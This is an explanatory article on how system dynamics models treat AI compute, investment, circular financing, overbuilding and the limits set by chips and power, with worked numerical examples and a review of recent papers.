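# System dynamics models of AI capability, investment and adoption

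## Stocks, flows and feedback loops, and the AI models built from them

System dynamics is a method of modelling how a system changes over time. The modeller represents the system as quantities that build up or drain away, writes equations for the rates at which they do so, and uses a computer to calculate how the quantities change. Managers, city planners, epidemiologists and ecologists have used it. In the last few years, a small number of researchers have applied it, or something very close to it, to artificial intelligence. They want to know how money, computing power and research contribute to the growth of AI, and what could slow it.

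### Stocks, flows and the step forward in time

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and that someone could measure at a single moment. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, so it only makes sense per unit of time. Take a country with 100 units of compute, meaning computing power for training or running AI (a unit could be a hall of chips of some fixed size). Over one year, firms install 30 units and retire 20 old ones. The 100 is a stock, the 30 and the 20 are flows, and at the end of the year the country has 110 units. As an equation:

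stock at the end = stock at the start + length of the step × (inflow − outflow)

110 = 100 + 1 × (30 − 20)

A simulation repeats this calculation for as many years as the modeller chooses. Starting from the 110, the computer works out the next year's flows, then adds the inflows to the stock and subtracts the outflows.

People make mistakes even with this simple arithmetic. If installations drop from 30 to 25 in the second year while retirements stay at 20, compute still grows, from 110 to 115. Compute falls only if installations drop below retirements, so a slump in chip sales doesn't necessarily reduce it.

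A modeller can take the 30 from a forecast, which makes installations exogenous, meaning they are set outside the model. Or the modeller can write a rule, for example that firms each year install 30 per cent of the compute they already have, because revenue from existing compute pays for the next batch. Installations are then endogenous, meaning the model calculates them, and they change when the stock changes.

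This choice determines what a model can show. *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) simulates the electricity demand of data centres from 1980 to 2060. It calculates prices, energy efficiency and the limits on chips and grid connections inside the model, takes internet access as an outside input, and leaves out government regulation, so no government reacts in its runs however steeply demand climbs. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how a technology gap between two rival economies widens or closes, but takes each economy's savings rate as given. Every model has to leave something out, but readers should check what lies outside the boundary before interpreting the results.

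### What three structures produce

Suppose firms install new compute equal to 30 per cent of the existing stock each year and retire 20 per cent of the stock, which implies an average working life of five years. More compute brings in more money, which buys more compute. This is a reinforcing loop, a circle of causes in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. More compute also means more chips reach the end of their lives, which reduces the stock. This is a balancing loop, in which a change leads to pressure against it. Because installations exceed retirements by 10 per cent of the stock each year, compute grows exponentially, from 100 to 110, 121 and 133 in the first three years and to 259 after ten.

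The length of the time step slightly changes the result. With half-year steps, the first year ends at 110.25 instead of 110, because the units added in the first half contribute to growth in the second. As the steps shrink towards zero, the year-end figure approaches about 110.5. Modellers therefore shorten the step until the result stops changing.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* has the same skeleton, written for money instead of chips. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) sets the rate of change of capital, K, at

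dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ

where r is the intensity of reinvestment, δ is the rate of wear, and χ is spending on operations and compliance, which rises with the AI's capability. With r at 0.3, ζ at 1, δ at 0.2 and χ at zero, this is the compute example again. The exponent ζ (zeta) is the delicate part. At exactly 1 the growth is exponential. Above 1, and still with no χ, the growth rate itself rises as capital accumulates, and below 1 it sinks. So a steady exponential depends on an assumption about proportions that the modeller needs to defend.

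It is also hard to judge intuitively how soon exponential growth will reach a limit. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) consider a case in which AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. This shortens the doubling time from about 23 years to about five, so finding twice as much energy would delay the limit by about five years. The result depends on a constant growth rate, which a balancing loop would prevent.

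To add such a loop to the example, suppose customers will pay for the work of at most 500 units. Firms still replace the units they retire, but their yearly net addition is now 12.5 per cent of the stock multiplied by the share of demand not yet served. With 100 units in place, four-fifths of demand is unserved, so the net addition is 100 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10. The first year is the same as before, with 30 units added, 20 retired and 110 left. Net additions then rise to between 15 and 16 units a year around year 12, when about half the demand is served, and shrink afterwards, so the total follows an S-curve towards 500. System dynamics modellers call small recurring patterns like this one archetypes, and this archetype is named "limits to growth". Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, use archetypes to review the technical, economic, ecological and social limits on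 scaling AI.

The model can also include a delay, which is the time between a cause and its effect. Data centres take years to plan, connect and build, so in this version additions depend on the unserved share six years earlier, and compute is assumed to have been steady at 100 before the start. The delay produces what modellers call overshoot. Compute passes 500 in year 21, because firms are still building for the shortage of year 14, and peaks at 561 in year 27. In the year after year 30, firms retire 110 units and install only about 103. The total falls to 481 around year 43, then settles back towards 500.

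| Year | Reinforcing loop wins, no limit | With a limit of 500 | With the limit and a six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 230 | 256 |
| 20 | 673 | 375 | 492 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 459 | 551 |
| 40 | 4,526 | 488 | 485 |

The first and last columns are almost the same for the first ten years, so someone with only those ten years of data could not tell unlimited growth from growth that ends in a glut. Cutting the delay to two years removes the overshoot, because two-year-old information is recent enough at this pace of growth. A faster-growing industry would need newer information to avoid overshooting.

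More complex models can produce more erratic behaviour. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a model that couples the spread of new technologies to the allocation of investment. When diffusion or investment is high, the model produces booms and busts that are temporarily chaotic.

### Where the method came from

The field began with an attempt to explain swings of this kind. Jay Forrester, who had a background in science and engineering, became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's new management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell on a three-year cycle, and the business cycle did not account for it. Forrester worked through the plants' stocks, flows and hiring decisions by hand and traced the cycle to how the firm itself hired and laid off workers. His colleagues wrote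 the first simulation languages for the method in 1958 and 1959, and he published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961.

In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group concerned about the strain of population growth on the planet, asked him whether the method could handle the whole world. He drafted a first model on the flight home. Its best-known descendant, World3, was used for *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and simulated population, industry, resources, agriculture and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Under a wide range of growth assumptions, exponential growth met finite resources, people noticed late, and the simulated economy collapsed during the twenty-first century. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) examine whether a newer version can capture the effect of computing, including AI data centres, on the planet's resources.

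### Diagrams and simulations

Many studies in this tradition contain causal loop diagrams but no equations. A causal loop diagram shows variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions, and a double stroke across the arrow marks a delay. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, or none, and balancing if it has an odd number.

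Such a drawing is useful for finding loops but poor for predicting what they do. In the compute example, lowering the installation rate from 30 to 15 per cent of the stock makes compute shrink by 5 per cent a year instead of growing by 10 per cent, yet the diagram stays the same. The signs can also mislead. A plus sign from installations to compute suggests that compute falls when installations fall, but in the earlier case of 25 installed and 20 retired, compute still grew. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mark stocks and flows separately in their graphs so that each graph translates into exactly one set of equations. They then derive a threshold that the loops must pass before AI progress accelerates on its own, and compare it with existing data, which is a third option besides drawing and simulating.

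Three papers from the 2026 System Dynamics Conference diagram feedback loops without quantifying them. *From hybris to eudaimonia?* (Struben, 2026) shows the loops through which the AI industry comes to depend on its own growth and on exuberant expectations. *AI sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a nation and its adversary compete for control over AI. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* (Zeijlemaker and Alhaddad, 2026) examines why organisations invest heavily in AI and get little back, and leaves quantification to future research. These diagrams can support a claim that a loop exists, but they can't show whether or when it is strong enough to matter.

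Running a simulation does not automatically fix this. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a working simulation of capability, public harm and regulation that they built during AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1 and say that for them the output "mainly serves as a consistency check". If a curve looks absurd, they look for the faulty arrow. That is a sensible way to use a model whose numbers nobody has measured, but the plausible-looking curves provide no independent evidence, because the builders' sense of what was plausible helped to shape them.

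### The models so far

The other simulations focus more on economics. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links investment, compute, the automation of tasks and economic output in a single feedback loop. According to Özgün and colleagues, Paccou and Wijnhoven (2024) ran four scenarios of AI's electricity use up to 2035. Moosavihaghighi (2025) simulated how taxes on AI, limits on automation and retraining would affect unemployment and inequality.

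Each of these covers part of the system. A model of the whole would join at least five things: the revenue AI earns, the compute that revenue buys, the research talent at work, the capability that results, and the regulation introduced in response to that capability. No title in the *Conference Proceedings* (2025) or *Conference Proceedings* (2026) of the International System Dynamics Conference, the field's annual conference, indicates a model that joins all five. Such a model may still exist, since a paper can cover more than its title suggests. But many of the entries that mention AI are about using language models to build system dynamics models, and most of the rest cover a single topic, such as energy, jobs or software quality.

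The table below shows a selection of models, and none of them has all five either. Research talent is the least common of the five. Clancy and Naugle include a nation's workforce in their diagram, while Cunningham and colleagues hold human research labour fixed in their baseline.

| Authors or title | Year | Question | Endogenous | Simulated or drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paccou and Wijnhoven | 2024 | How much electricity will AI use by 2035? | Electricity use, shaped by grid limits, public concern and efficiency | Simulated, four scenarios |
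| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 2025 | What limits the scaling of AI? | Technical, economic, ecological and social pressures | Review built on archetypes |
| *GATE* | 2025 | What does AI automation do to the economy? | Investment, compute, automation, output | Simulated |
| Özgün and colleagues | 2025 | How much energy will data centres need? | Prices, efficiency, chip and grid limits | Simulated, 1980–2060 |
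| Moosavihaghighi | 2025 | How does AI affect inequality and unemployment? | AI investment, productivity, employment, inequality | Simulated |
| Guliyeva and colleagues | 2025 | Can World3 capture the impact of computing? | Population, industry, resources, agriculture, pollution | Existing simulation, tested for a new use |
| *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* | 2025 | When could self-improvement run away, and what bounds it? | Capital, compute, power, capability | Equations, with bounds derived |
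| *Toward a new AI winter?* | 2026 | Why might AI go through booms and busts? | Diffusion, investment, production of technologies | Simulated |
| WillPetillo and colleagues | 2026 | Can public harm lead to regulation that limits AI? | Capability, harms, public grievance, regulation | Simulated |
| Clancy and Naugle | 2026 | How does control of AI shape national power? | National AI capacity and a rival's moves | Drawn |
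| Zeijlemaker and Alhaddad | 2026 | Why does AI adoption disappoint? | Investment, inequality, security threats | Drawn |
| Struben | 2026 | Where is the AI industry's present path leading? | Dependence on growth, expectations, crowding out | Drawn |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 2026 | How soon would AI-driven growth exhaust energy supplies? | Energy use and depletion; the growth rate is an input | Algebra, backed by a simulation |
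| Sytsma | 2026 | When does an early lead in AI become permanent? | Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware | Simulated, thousands of runs |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2026 | Can AI progress accelerate without more people or chips? | Algorithmic efficiency, capability | Equations, with a threshold set against data |

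## Modelling investment: revenue, expectations and borrowed money

AI companies buy computing power partly with what they earn and partly with money from elsewhere. Their earnings drive the reinforcing loop of the previous section, in which existing compute generates the money to buy more. The example there reduced this loop to one number, the 30 per cent of the existing stock that firms installed each year. A modeller has to break that number into its parts to find out what would happen if customers paid less or lenders became less willing to lend.

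### Capacity on order and capacity in use

We can measure compute by what the equipment cost. Capacity in use, K, is equipment that is running. Capacity on order, O, is equipment that firms have committed money to but can't run yet, because the chips haven't arrived or the building has no power. New orders add to O. Equipment moves from O to K when its data centre opens, and leaves K when it wears out.

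The numbers here are illustrative round figures that keep the arithmetic short. Each dollar of equipment in use earns $0.40 a year, and firms reinvest 60 per cent of that, or $0.24. Outside finance adds $0.40 a year for every dollar of equipment in use, so new orders come to $0.64. Equipment lasts five years on average, so a fifth of K retires each year. Building takes two years on average, so half of O opens each year.

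change in O over a year = 0.64K − 0.5O

change in K over a year = 0.5O − 0.2K

If building took no time, orders would go straight into use and K would grow by 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44, or 44 per cent a year.

With the delay, look for a growth rate g at which both stocks grow in step. Then gO = 0.64K − 0.5O and gK = 0.5O − 0.2K. The second equation gives O = 2(g + 0.2)K, and putting that into the first gives

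(g + 0.5)(g + 0.2) = 0.32

g² + 0.7g − 0.22 = 0

g = (−0.7 + √1.37) / 2 = 0.235

So growth drops to 23.5 per cent a year, although customers pay the same as before, because money is tied up in half-built data centres. At this rate of growth, firms have 87 cents on order, earning nothing, for every dollar in use. Without the outside finance, the 0.64 becomes 0.24, the 0.32 becomes 0.12, and growth falls to 2.7 per cent.

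| | Built at once | Two-year average delay |
|---|---|---|
| With outside finance | 44% a year | 23.5% a year |
| Without outside finance | 4% a year | 2.7% a year |

A longer delay slows growth but can't turn it into decline. Growth depends on whether each dollar of equipment in use leads to more than $0.20 of new orders, the amount needed to replace what wears out. Firms that invest only from their own revenue, and reinvest 60 per cent of it, therefore need to earn at least 33 cents on the dollar. But with outside finance fixed at $0.40, capacity would grow by 12 per cent a year even if the equipment earned nothing. No financier would accept that for long, so the model needs a rule for when outside money comes and when it stops.

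### Finance that depends on expected revenue

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes AI as a chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, with expectations of productivity feeding back into finance. In his account, capability makes productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it, so expectations can exceed results. He says the framework is conceptual and isn't a dynamic model. Simulating it would require specifying how expectations form.

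One simple rule is smoothing. Each year lenders (the word covers shareholders and other outside investors here) compare the revenue growth they expected with the growth that occurred, and close half the gap. If they expected 20 per cent and revenue grew by 10, they now expect 15:

new expectation = old expectation + (actual growth − old expectation) / 2

Outside finance then depends on the growth lenders expect. When they expect growth of 23.5 per cent, they supply one dollar for each dollar of revenue, which matches the $0.40 in the first version. They supply half as much if they expect half that growth, and nothing if they expect none.

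This creates a second reinforcing loop, in which faster growth raises expectations, higher expectations bring in outside finance, and that finance pays for faster growth. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Here a 1 per cent rise in expected growth raises outside finance by 1 per cent. That raises total orders by 0.625 per cent, because outside finance pays for $0.40 of every $0.64 of orders. Each 1 per cent rise in orders, if it continues, raises the growth rate by 1.16 per cent. The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.625 × 1.16, or about 0.73.

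If lenders expect one percentage point more growth, actual growth rises by about 0.73 of a point, so in hindsight most of their optimism seems justified. Because this response is below 1, growth still gradually returns to 23.5 per cent after a surprise. If lenders reacted about 40 per cent more strongly to a change in expected growth, the response would exceed 1, and a small surprise in either direction would move growth ever further from its starting point.

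A bust happens only if something disappoints the lenders. Suppose customers will spend at most $100 a year on AI, however much capacity there is. (How fast real customers adopt AI needs a separate model.) The simulation starts with $100 of equipment in use and lenders expecting 23.5 per cent.

| Year | In use | On order | Revenue | New orders | Outside finance within new orders | Revenue per dollar in use |
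|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87 | 40 | 64 | 40 | $0.40 |
| 4 | 233 | 203 | 93 | 149 | 93 | $0.40 |
| 5 | 288 | 250 | 100 | 126 | 66 | $0.35 |
| 6 | 355 | 251 | 100 | 93 | 33 | $0.28 |
| 7 | 410 | 218 | 100 | 76 | 16 | $0.24 |
| 9 | 442 | 161 | 100 | 64 | 4 | $0.23 |
| 15 | 358 | 121 | 100 | 60 | 0 | $0.28 |

In year 5 the equipment could do $115 of work and customers buy $100 of it. Revenue grows by 7 per cent that year, but lenders had expected 23.5 per cent, and they cut their lending by nearly a third. Orders fall by 57 per cent between year 4 and year 9. Capacity in use grows by more than half over the same period, as data centres ordered in good years open in a market that has stopped growing. Revenue never falls in this run, and the bust is entirely in orders, so chip makers and builders would feel it first.

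The lenders' slowness explains only part of the glut. If they had responded in full to each year's growth, capacity would still have peaked at 398, compared with 442. By year 5 firms already had 288 in use and 250 on order, and a change of plans could not undo what had been built.

Borrowing makes it worse, because it adds a third stock, debt, which does not shrink when the equipment wears out. Outside finance in the run totals $446 from year 0 to year 9. If all of it were loans at 8 per cent, interest alone would be $36 a year. Firms have $40 left after reinvesting 60 per cent of their revenue, and they still have to pay for electricity and staff, so they would have to cut reinvestment or default. If the money had come from shareholders instead, the shares would have lost value, but the firms would not have missed any payments.

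*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes a version of this loop in which lenders look at contracts instead of past revenue. Long-term commitments to buy computing power support the value of the companies that hold them, that value determines how much the companies can borrow, and the loans pay for more infrastructure. If investors begin to doubt that the commitments will last, the companies lose value, can borrow less, and find it harder to refinance old loans. Because contracts can cover many years, this kind of finance could exceed actual sales by more than the smoothing rule allows.

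*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, offers a little evidence on whether real forecasters smooth their expectations. It cites Goldman Sachs's finding that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the capital spending of the largest cloud companies to grow by roughly 20 per cent. It grew by more than 50 per cent both times. Someone who closed half the gap after 2024 would have expected at least 35 per cent for 2025, so the analysts adjusted more slowly than the smoothing rule assumes. However, they were forecasting spending, not revenue, and two years is a very short record, so the rule remains a guess.

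### Cycles in a model without lenders

*Toward a new AI winter?*, by Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti, gets booms and busts out of even simpler ingredients. There are no lenders in their model and nobody forms an expectation. Supply x, demand y and investment z push on one another directly:

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment z creates supply x at rate b, and supply decays at rate d. Demand y recovers at rate r towards a ceiling u, the size of the market, and falls when supply meets it, so y behaves like unserved demand. The term αxy is the rate at which supply and demand meet. This uses up demand and attracts new investment, which fades at rate c. The form comes from ecology, where the same term describes predators meeting prey.

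Roman and Bertolotti set b at 0.025, c and d at 0.05, r at 0.01 and u at 100, and then vary α, which governs how strongly investment responds to sales. Two thresholds divide the results. The lower one is

α₀ = cd / (bu) = 0.001

Below it, investment is too weak to sustain any supply. Above it, the three quantities settle at constant values, until α reaches an upper threshold. The general formula for that one is long, but with c equal to d, as here, it reduces to

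α_c = (5c² + √(25c⁴ + 8c³r)) / (2bu) ≈ 0.005

Above α_c the model never settles. Supply, demand and investment rise and fall in a regular cycle for ever, without any shock from outside.

The steady state helps explain why. There, the unserved share of the market is α₀/α, which is half at α = 0.002 but only about a fifth at the upper threshold. With so little unserved demand, a modest surplus of supply uses it up, and investment then collapses for lack of sales. Demand recovers at only 1 per cent per unit of time, while supply and investment decay at 5 per cent, so a long slump follows before sales pick up and investment surges again.

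The network version gives ten technologies their own copies of these equations and links each to about five others. The market ceiling, fixed until now, becomes a variable for each technology:

du/dt = σ × max(0, Σyₖ − y)

The sum runs over the neighbouring technologies, and σ is the rate at which demand for them spills over. For example, demand for chatbots can enlarge the market for chips. The max(0, …) prevents a market from shrinking.

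With α and σ both at 0.001, the network overshoots once and settles. Raising σ to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts, even though α is only a fifth of the value a single product needs for cycles. This may be because the ceiling u is in the denominator of both thresholds, so both fall to a fifth when a market grows fivefold. Investment that is safe in a small market therefore becomes destabilising as the market grows. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at even lower values.

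Roman and Bertolotti call these cycles chaotic, meaning that two runs from almost the same starting point drift apart exponentially. They tested this by changing the starting demand by 0.01 and measuring the gap between the runs, which widened at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time. The chaos ends when demand falls to zero after a series of generally growing swings.

Their evidence that real markets behave like this comes from non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people traded in a speculative craze. They compared their curves with 6.1 million NFT transactions from June 2017 to April 2021 and found a similar pattern of sharp peaks and collapses. The resemblance is only in shape, since they did not fit the parameters to the data and say they chose the values to illustrate typical behaviour. They also did not test the full model on AI investment, sales or prices.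 Their warning of a new AI winter, a slump in AI funding like that of the 1980s, is therefore an extrapolation from a market in collectibles, and they say the model doesn't predict timing.

NFTs are also an awkward comparison, since people bought many of them to resell, whereas a large share of AI's customers buy it to get work done. For policy, Roman and Bertolotti recommend open standards and shared knowledge to help innovation spread, yet in their own full model a higher spillover rate sets off the chaos. They answer that openness also spreads links more evenly, which raises the threshold. That is possible, but they don't show that the second effect outweighs the first.

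### Overbuilding by firms that make no mistakes

In the smoothing model, the boom depends on lenders misjudging the market. *The AI investment race* (2026) instead attributes the excess investment to competition between firms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published this working paper in July.

A textbook contest shows how this can happen. Four firms with perfect forecasts compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. A firm that spends a little more takes business from the other three, so each raises its spending until another dollar wins only a dollar's worth of market. With n firms and a prize V, each firm ends up spending V(n − 1)/n², which is $18.75 billion here, or $75 billion in total. If each had spent a tenth as much, the shares would have been the same and the firms would have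 saved $67.5 billion between them.

AI data centres do useful work, so not all spending in the real race is a bidding war. The working paper estimates how much of it is, using a model in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the more cautious baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, meaning the level best for society as a whole. Where demand is less elastic, so that lower prices bring in fewer new sales, the ratio rises to about three. A plausible reason is that extra capacity in such a market mostly takes customers from rivals and creates little new business.

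In this model, disappointing revenue leads to a bust, and bigger booms end in deeper busts. AI hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell it in a slump get poor prices, and the losses grow with debt. Firms that rush to commit money early, through loans or stakes in one another, make a bust more likely.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a contest model of the same kind to compare two futures. In the first, AI delivers all the expected revenue. In the second, productivity is half the expected level and some of the financing between firms unravels. In the model, the sector's surplus after capital spending and debt payments shrinks as firms commit more, and it can turn negative in the second case. The report adds that shortages of chips and grid equipment may make the overbuilding worse, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and remain bound by them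 if demand is lower than expected.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If overbuilding happens because lenders extrapolate, better information should shrink the boom. If it happens because firms are in a contest, better information may do nothing, since each firm already knows that the total is too high and still loses by holding back alone. Goswami describes the big technology companies as being in this position, because overinvesting costs them money but they could lose the business if they fall behind.

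The range from 1.5 to 3 is wide, and where AI falls within it depends on how much more work customers would buy at lower prices. That is hard to measure while prices and products both change within months. The efficient level is calculated by the model, not observed, so nobody can check the ratio directly. The result still supports worries about overinvestment more strongly than the NFT comparison does, because it starts from the firms' own accounts.

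### Circular financing

Some of the outside finance comes from the industry's own suppliers. The BIS defines circular financing as an arrangement in which chip makers and hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres) take stakes in AI developers or smaller cloud providers, which in return commit to buying chips or computing power for years. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying millions of Nvidia's processors. OpenAI's finance chief acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Another chip maker, AMD, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares as part of a deal to deploy AMD chips. Such commitments can shrink. Goswami cites a CNBC report from March 2026 in which Nvidia's chief executive said that a $30 billion investment in OpenAI might be the last.

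The smoothing model can show how such a deal affects expectations. Suppose customers spend $100 in each of two years, and in the second year a supplier also invests $10 in an AI company, which spends it on the supplier's computing power. Reported revenue grows by 10 per cent, although customers' spending hasn't grown. Lenders who had expected no growth, and who look only at reported revenue, mistake the extra $10 for demand. They now expect 5 per cent growth and, under the earlier rule, put in about $23. To keep reported growth at 10 per cent, the supplier would have to put in $21 in the third year and $33 in the fourth.

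In real life, lenders can read the announcements and some of the computing power serves paying customers, so it is unclear how far the deals mislead anyone. The asset manager Acadian argues in *Straight talk about circular deals in AI* that partnerships between firms are not inherently alarming, and that cross-holdings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stock-market bubble. It says such deals would become a concern if they led firms to sell shares to outsiders or take on a lot of debt, perhaps hidden. Goswami also notes that vendor finance is ordinary in some industries (Boeing finances purchases of its aircraft), and asks whether the AI deals create demand or hide the lack of it.

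He places the deals within a causal loop diagram of the whole investment cycle. It has two reinforcing loops:

- The speculative loop, R1, runs from investors' belief in AI to funding for AI developers, then to infrastructure, chip sales, circular financing and back to belief.
- The demand loop, R2, runs from AI revenue to the hyperscalers' capital spending, then to infrastructure, cheaper access, wider adoption and more revenue.

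R2 is the loop from compute to revenue described at the start of this section, and R1 plays the role of outside finance. Goswami's main point is that R1 can continue on confidence alone, whereas R2 needs customers. When R1 gets far ahead of R2, nothing sustains investment if confidence is lost.

Six balancing loops push the other way:

| Loop | How it slows investment |
|---|---|
| B1, revenue gap | Investors see how far spending exceeds revenue and lose confidence |
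| B2, efficiency | Cheaper AI reduces margins and the hardware each task needs |
| B3, systemic risk | Tight credit spreads stress through linked financing deals |
| B4, open-source substitution | Free models draw customers away from paid ones |
| B5, energy prices | Data centres push up power prices, which makes AI dearer to use |
| B6, geopolitical fragmentation | Concentrated AI power leads governments to restrict chip exports |

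B4 works in both directions, since free models also make products cheaper to build and so speed up adoption. B3 seems mislabelled, because Goswami describes stress at one firm causing stress at the next, which is a reinforcing loop of decline. In a simulation, a reinforcing loop would bring down the system that a balancing loop would steady. *The AI investment race* supports the reinforcing reading with a network analysis showing that one firm's failure can spread through chains of financial exposure, especially where a few firms dominate the network.

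Goswami acknowledges using generative AI to help with the loop analysis. His diagram has no equations, so readers can't use it to calculate how far R1 can outpace R2 before confidence collapses.

Goswami expects a "productive bubble", in which investors lose money but the infrastructure survives, as it did after the railway and telecoms booms. During the dotcom boom, American telecoms firms laid around 80 million miles of optical fibre, 85 to 95 per cent of which was unused at the peak. Cheap bandwidth later made new businesses possible. The comparison suits buildings and power connections better than chips. If a fifth of the equipment retires each year, as in the two-stock model, only about a third remains after five years, so customers would have to come much sooner than they did for fibre.

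### Spending, revenue and borrowing up to late 2026

Spending is still rising steeply in the latest accounts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and finds a record of over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The four companies' plans for the full year have risen from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion. These totals include non-AI spending. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms were late delivering capacity. In the two-stock model, the delayed equipment remains in O, so a lower spending figure for this reason does not indicate weaker demand.

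Revenue is harder to measure. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*), but cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and hosting. Goswami's figures separate out AI but are older. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp rise in borrowing through bonds and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

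| Measure | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four largest firms | Third quarter of 2026 | Over $210bn, up 84% in a year | Fitzgerald |
| Planned capital spending, same firms | 2026 | $720–740bn | Fitzgerald |
| AI investment, same firms | 2024–25 | About $560bn | Goswami |
| AI-specific revenue, same firms | 2024–25 | About $35bn | Goswami |
| OpenAI's revenue | End of 2025 | About $20bn a year | Goswami |
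| Bonds issued by AI firms | 2025 | $243bn, against $79bn in 2023 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Private credit loans outstanding to AI firms | 2025 | $200bn, from near zero in 2016 | Aldasoro and colleagues |

By Goswami's figures, the four firms earned about six cents for every dollar they invested, far below the 40 cents in the illustrative model. At six cents and with no outside finance, capacity in that model would shrink by about 15 per cent a year. The comparison is too harsh, because much of the $560 billion had gone into equipment that was not yet running or had only just started. Still, it suggests that AI revenue did not pay for the boom in those two years.

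Most of the rest came from the firms' other businesses. Google and Meta could pay for data centres out of advertising profits, which the model counts as outside finance because they don't depend on AI revenue. Managers can keep spending these profits for years without asking a bank, but the amount is limited. The research firm CreditSights projected that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies would take 94 per cent of their operating cash flow in 2025 and 2026, after dividends and share buybacks. To spend more than their cash flow allows, they have to borrow, and the bond figures suggest that the sector has started to. Acadian's condition about high debt is therefore closer to being met than it was in 2023. On hidden debt, the BIS says that firms typically disclose the terms of their private deals poorly and warns that some may have pledged the same asset more than once.

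The consultancy Bain, as Goswami reports, estimated that the AI industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending, and expected a shortfall of $800 billion even if firms reinvested all their savings from AI. OpenAI alone would need about $200 billion in annual revenue by then to make a profit, so it would have to grow by 59 per cent a year for five years. Its revenue more than tripled in 2025, so the target isn't absurd, but very few companies sustain such growth from a base of $20 billion.

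*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) divides the path from expected to realised returns into four steps. Capital spending has to produce usable compute, customers have to pay for it, they have to get value from it, and the firm has to keep some of that value as cash. The risk of a bubble grows when investors price shares as if the last step will happen, while the evidence comes mainly from the first two. The record quarter is therefore weak evidence of health. Orders in the smoothing model also reach a record in year 4, one year before lenders start to withdraw, and up to that point the figures are identical to those of a boom that never ends. Revenue per dollar of equipment in use is the first figure to differ between the two cases, and Goswami wants companies to report their AI revenue consistently so that investors can calculate it.

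## Modelling the limits set by chips, power and data centres

In the two-stock model of the previous section, half of the equipment on order came into use each year, however much firms had ordered. That is realistic only while chip makers and electricity companies can keep up with demand. In a model with physical limits, the amount of equipment that comes into use each year depends on the supply of chips and power, and when either runs short, spending more money doesn't increase it.

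*Feeding the Machine*, the simulation of data centres from 1980 to 2060, includes limits of this kind. Özgün and colleagues built it at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises on energy projects. It models AI data centres separately from general-purpose ones, which handle ordinary work such as storage and web hosting.

### Three stocks that fill together

The model has three stocks for each type: the number of data centres, their computing capacity in operations per second, and their power capacity in gigawatts (GW). A new data centre adds to all three at once, an arrangement modellers call a co-flow. Separate stocks are necessary because the proportions between them change as chips improve.

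Suppose 100 data centres together have 100 units of computing capacity and draw 10 GW (the numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative). In one year, firms close five average data centres and open ten new ones, each of which has 3 units of capacity and draws 0.15 GW.

| Stock | Start | Closed | Opened | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 | 5 | 10 | 105 | +5% |
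| Computing capacity | 100 | 5 | 30 | 125 | +25% |
| Power capacity, GW | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11 | +10% |

Computing capacity grows much faster than the number of data centres and faster than their power use, so counting buildings would miss most of the growth, and assuming that power use grows as fast as computing would overstate the load on the grid.

### The smaller of two ratios

Firms in the model plan new data centres according to unmet demand for computing. The share of those plans that goes ahead is

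share built = min(available power / required power, available chips / required chips)

where min means the smaller of the two. Suppose firms want to open 20 data centres that need 1 GW each. The grid can connect 15 GW that year, and chip makers can equip 16 data centres.

| Case | Power ratio | Chip ratio | Share built | Data centres opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15/20 = 0.75 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.75 | 15 |
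| A quarter more chips | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0.75 | 15 |
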